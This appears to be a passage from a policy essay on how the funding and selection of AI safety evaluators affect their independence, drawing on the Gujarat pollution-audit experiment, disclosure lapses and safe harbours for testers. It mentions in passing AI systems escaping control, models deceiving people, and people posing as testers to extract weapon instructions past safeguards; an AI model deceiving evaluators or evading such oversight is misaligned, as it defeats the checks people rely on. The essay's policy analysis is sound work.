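Open Philanthropy has also had close personal ties to AI companies. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its published account of the grant that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI at the time. This was unusually open, but readers could do little with the information except trust the grant less. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic,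 and Karnofsky took a job there in 2025.

Critics argue that this money compromises the groups that check Anthropic. In a post on X, Bass (2026) valued the Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. Bass said METR's funders depend on these shares and concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". That conclusion goes too far even if the figures are right, because Anthropic doesn't decide which grants a foundation makes. The more reasonable concern is that grantees know a foundation with much of its wealth in one company will have less to give away if that company's value falls.

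The funders respond that Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into a charitable vehicle, so any gain will pay for grants rather than his own spending. This answers the charge that he profits personally, but the charity's budget still depends on Anthropic's success. The funders can also point to grantees that have attacked the company. The Center for AI Safety received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, and in November 2026 it organised the statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

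A group could protect its independence by limiting how much of its budget can come from any one funder. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes this for an international body that would watch for AI systems escaping control, along with a limit on the share from any one region. But a limit works only if the funders' wealth comes from different sources. Suppose a tester has four funders that each provide 25% of its budget, and each keeps 60% of its wealth in Anthropic shares. If the share price halved, all four would lose 30% of their wealth. A better rule would also account for the sources of the funders' wealth.

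Anthropic's staff could also become an important source of money. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic had promised to match. These donors may prefer groups that share their view of the danger. A civil rights group that thinks talk of extinction distracts from discrimination would probably get less. Such gifts can influence the debate even if nobody changes their mind, because groups that already agree with the donors can hire more people.

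OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely on non-profit status alone to protect independence. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise more money than donors would give, and converted it into a more conventional company in October 2025. The original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company's board and a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and on helping society withstand risks from AI, and gave about $40 million to more than 200 American non-profits in an early round of grants. A safety group that took its money would depend on a funder that owns shares in an AI developer and controls it.

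### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution. As safeguards, the regulator already certified auditors and could remove those who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

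Even so, the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. An auditor known to be lenient could also expect more business.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

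1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements matched the colleges' measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

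Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a better choice of auditors cannot explain the result.

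About six months after the final audits, plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

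The experiment tested the four changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The changes probably depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could have bribed an auditor it hadn't chosen. A reputation for leniency would have remained valuable, even with repeat measurements, if plants had still chosen their auditors.

### How far the result applies to AI

AI companies now choose their evaluators much as the Gujarat plants did. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that Accenture was already the largest user of its coding tool, Claude Code. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding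 would be better but that neither existed yet. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that to be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture probably does not depend on Anthropic financially. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture also sells services that use Claude, so it has a commercial reason to want its customers to trust the model.

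Proposed laws might still let developers choose their own evaluators. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic's own draft for Congress would let a developer pay its evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but it would not by itself stop a company from replacing an evaluator who wrote an unfavorable one.

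Anthropic has elsewhere suggested assigning assessors by random draw, which was the first change in Gujarat. Developers could still pay, through a common pool. *Key Institutional Considerations* similarly recommends that companies fund evaluations without choosing the evaluator. The Gujarat results are a good reason to prefer this approach to certification and rotation alone, since the old system there had both.

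Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy. An engineer can measure smoke again two weeks later and compare it with a legal limit, but evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model is likely to deceive people. Two honest evaluators could disagree, and a bonus for matching each other might teach both to give the conventional answer. The method would work better for narrower questions, such as whether staff followed the company's own security procedures.

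AI also has far fewer auditors and companies to audit. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms worked as auditors, and each audit team could take up to 15 plants. If every plant had a 20% chance of a repeat check, a team with 15 plants had about a 96% chance of having at least one of its audits checked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator with two assessments a year would have a 36% chance. A regulator could solve this by repeating every important assessment, which would be expensive but possible with so few developers.

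A random draw also does little for independence if all the candidates share the same funders and friends. It might pick an evaluator with ties to a competitor, so someone would have to exclude conflicted candidates first. Finally, the Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest reports. AI companies may not have such a reason unless a regulator can act on what the evaluators find.

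### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosing industry ties takes little effort, but researchers often fail to do it. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in leading scientific journals. They searched public records for authors' recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, employment or joint research. They found that 49% of the papers had ties that the journals' rules required authors to disclose, but only 20% mentioned any link to these companies. Among papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Joint research was the most common type of tie, and some scientists may not have realised that they had to disclose it.

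Recusal did not work well either. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with recent company ties, and none of the published papers disclosed this. Some editors also handled papers by their own recent co-authors. This research is about social media, so the rates for AI may differ, but many of the same companies and universities are involved.

AI policy has also had lapses in disclosure. Casper and colleagues found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* omitted the company ties of five authors. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites a separate case, in which OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions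 and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics test built by the research group Epoch AI. Someone comparing OpenAI's score with a competitor's would have wanted to know about this access.

Stronger enforcement of disclosure rules might help. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests that journals audit old papers for undisclosed industry ties and retract any that have them. Retraction seems harsh for an honest oversight, and a published correction would give readers the same information.

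The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluation, called AEF-1, require evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the conditions do not cover recent employment, past consulting, pending job offers or an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Someone could therefore meet them while negotiating a job with the company under evaluation. The conditions also let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

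*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends measures that other kinds of auditors already use, including public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a company it has audited, and limits on selling the company other services. A waiting period would directly address the risk that the prospect of a job at the company influences an auditor's work. It would also make auditing less attractive to people who could earn far more at an AI company, so auditors might need higher pay.

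### Paying outsiders to take part

Governments can also pay for public participation, as the EU does for a few organisations on standards committees. California goes further in hearings on electricity, gas and other utilities, where a consumer group that intervenes can ask the state's Public Utilities Commission to order payment for its lawyers and experts. The group must show that taking part without payment would cause it significant financial hardship and that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The utility pays and recovers the money through its customers' bills.

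This spreads the cost over the people who benefit, which addresses Olson's problem. A few cents on each bill can pay for an expert whom no single customer would hire. The system has helped groups such as The Utility Reform Network take part in long technical cases for decades. It's hard to say how much this has lowered bills, because we can't know how the same cases would have ended without these groups.

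A group is paid only if the commission adopts at least part of what the group argued. The commission decides whether this has happened, so a group that constantly annoys it may worry about its next payment, and a group whose correct warning the commission ignored may get nothing. Groups also have to cover their costs until the case ends, which favours established ones.

A funding scheme for AI standards could charge developers above a certain size and pay groups for work on a proposed standard. A separate body should probably decide the payments, so that the people drafting the standard couldn't reward the groups they found easiest to work with.

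### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test a company's AI without its permission may lose their accounts or face legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. This has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Security research offers a precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to use the main federal anti-hacking law against good-faith security researchers. This policy reduced the threat of prosecution but does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

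A law could also protect researchers' accounts. It would need a workable definition of good faith, because someone trying to get instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards. Registering researchers beforehand would help distinguish them from people making false claims, though strict registration might exclude independent researchers and people in poorer countries.

Testers invited by a company need protection in their contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends setting out access rights in the agreement in advance, which makes it harder for the company to cut testers off when they find something worrying. It also warns that too much company control over testers' notes and records could undermine their independence. Neither a contract nor a safe harbour obliges a company to invite the same testers again, so only a legal right of access would fully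 remove the pressure on testers to please the company.

### When participation is only for show

Some critics think that outsiders can do harm by taking part, because their presence makes a decision look more widely supported than it is. Abdalla and Abdalla apply this criticism to the Partnership on AI, quoting a complaint from within it that neither MIT nor any non-profit had "any power in this partnership" and that their involvement mainly gave the companies legitimacy. Access Now, a human rights group, left the partnership in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

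Non-profits had seats on the partnership's board by then, which evidently wasn't enough to satisfy these critics. The partnership has no power over its members' products, so a company could listen to objections at a meeting and still release the same model. But two complaints don't show that the partnership never influenced anyone, and companies rarely announce that a critic changed their minds.

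Gyges makes a similar argument about METR's place inside Anthropic. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has, so Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a check on the company could weaken the case for real oversight. Politicians might well decide that a company hosting independent evaluators needs no regulator. But METR's role isn't purely for show, because it told readers that Anthropic had removed evidence from its report.

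Before agreeing to take part, an outside group can ask whether the text is still open to change, whether it will see the same documents as the companies, and whether it may publish its disagreements. If all three answers are no, the group would probably have more influence by staying out and explaining why. Access Now could publish its reasons for leaving, but a participant in confidential talks, like those behind the Dumfries House Principles, may not be free to say what the others rejected.
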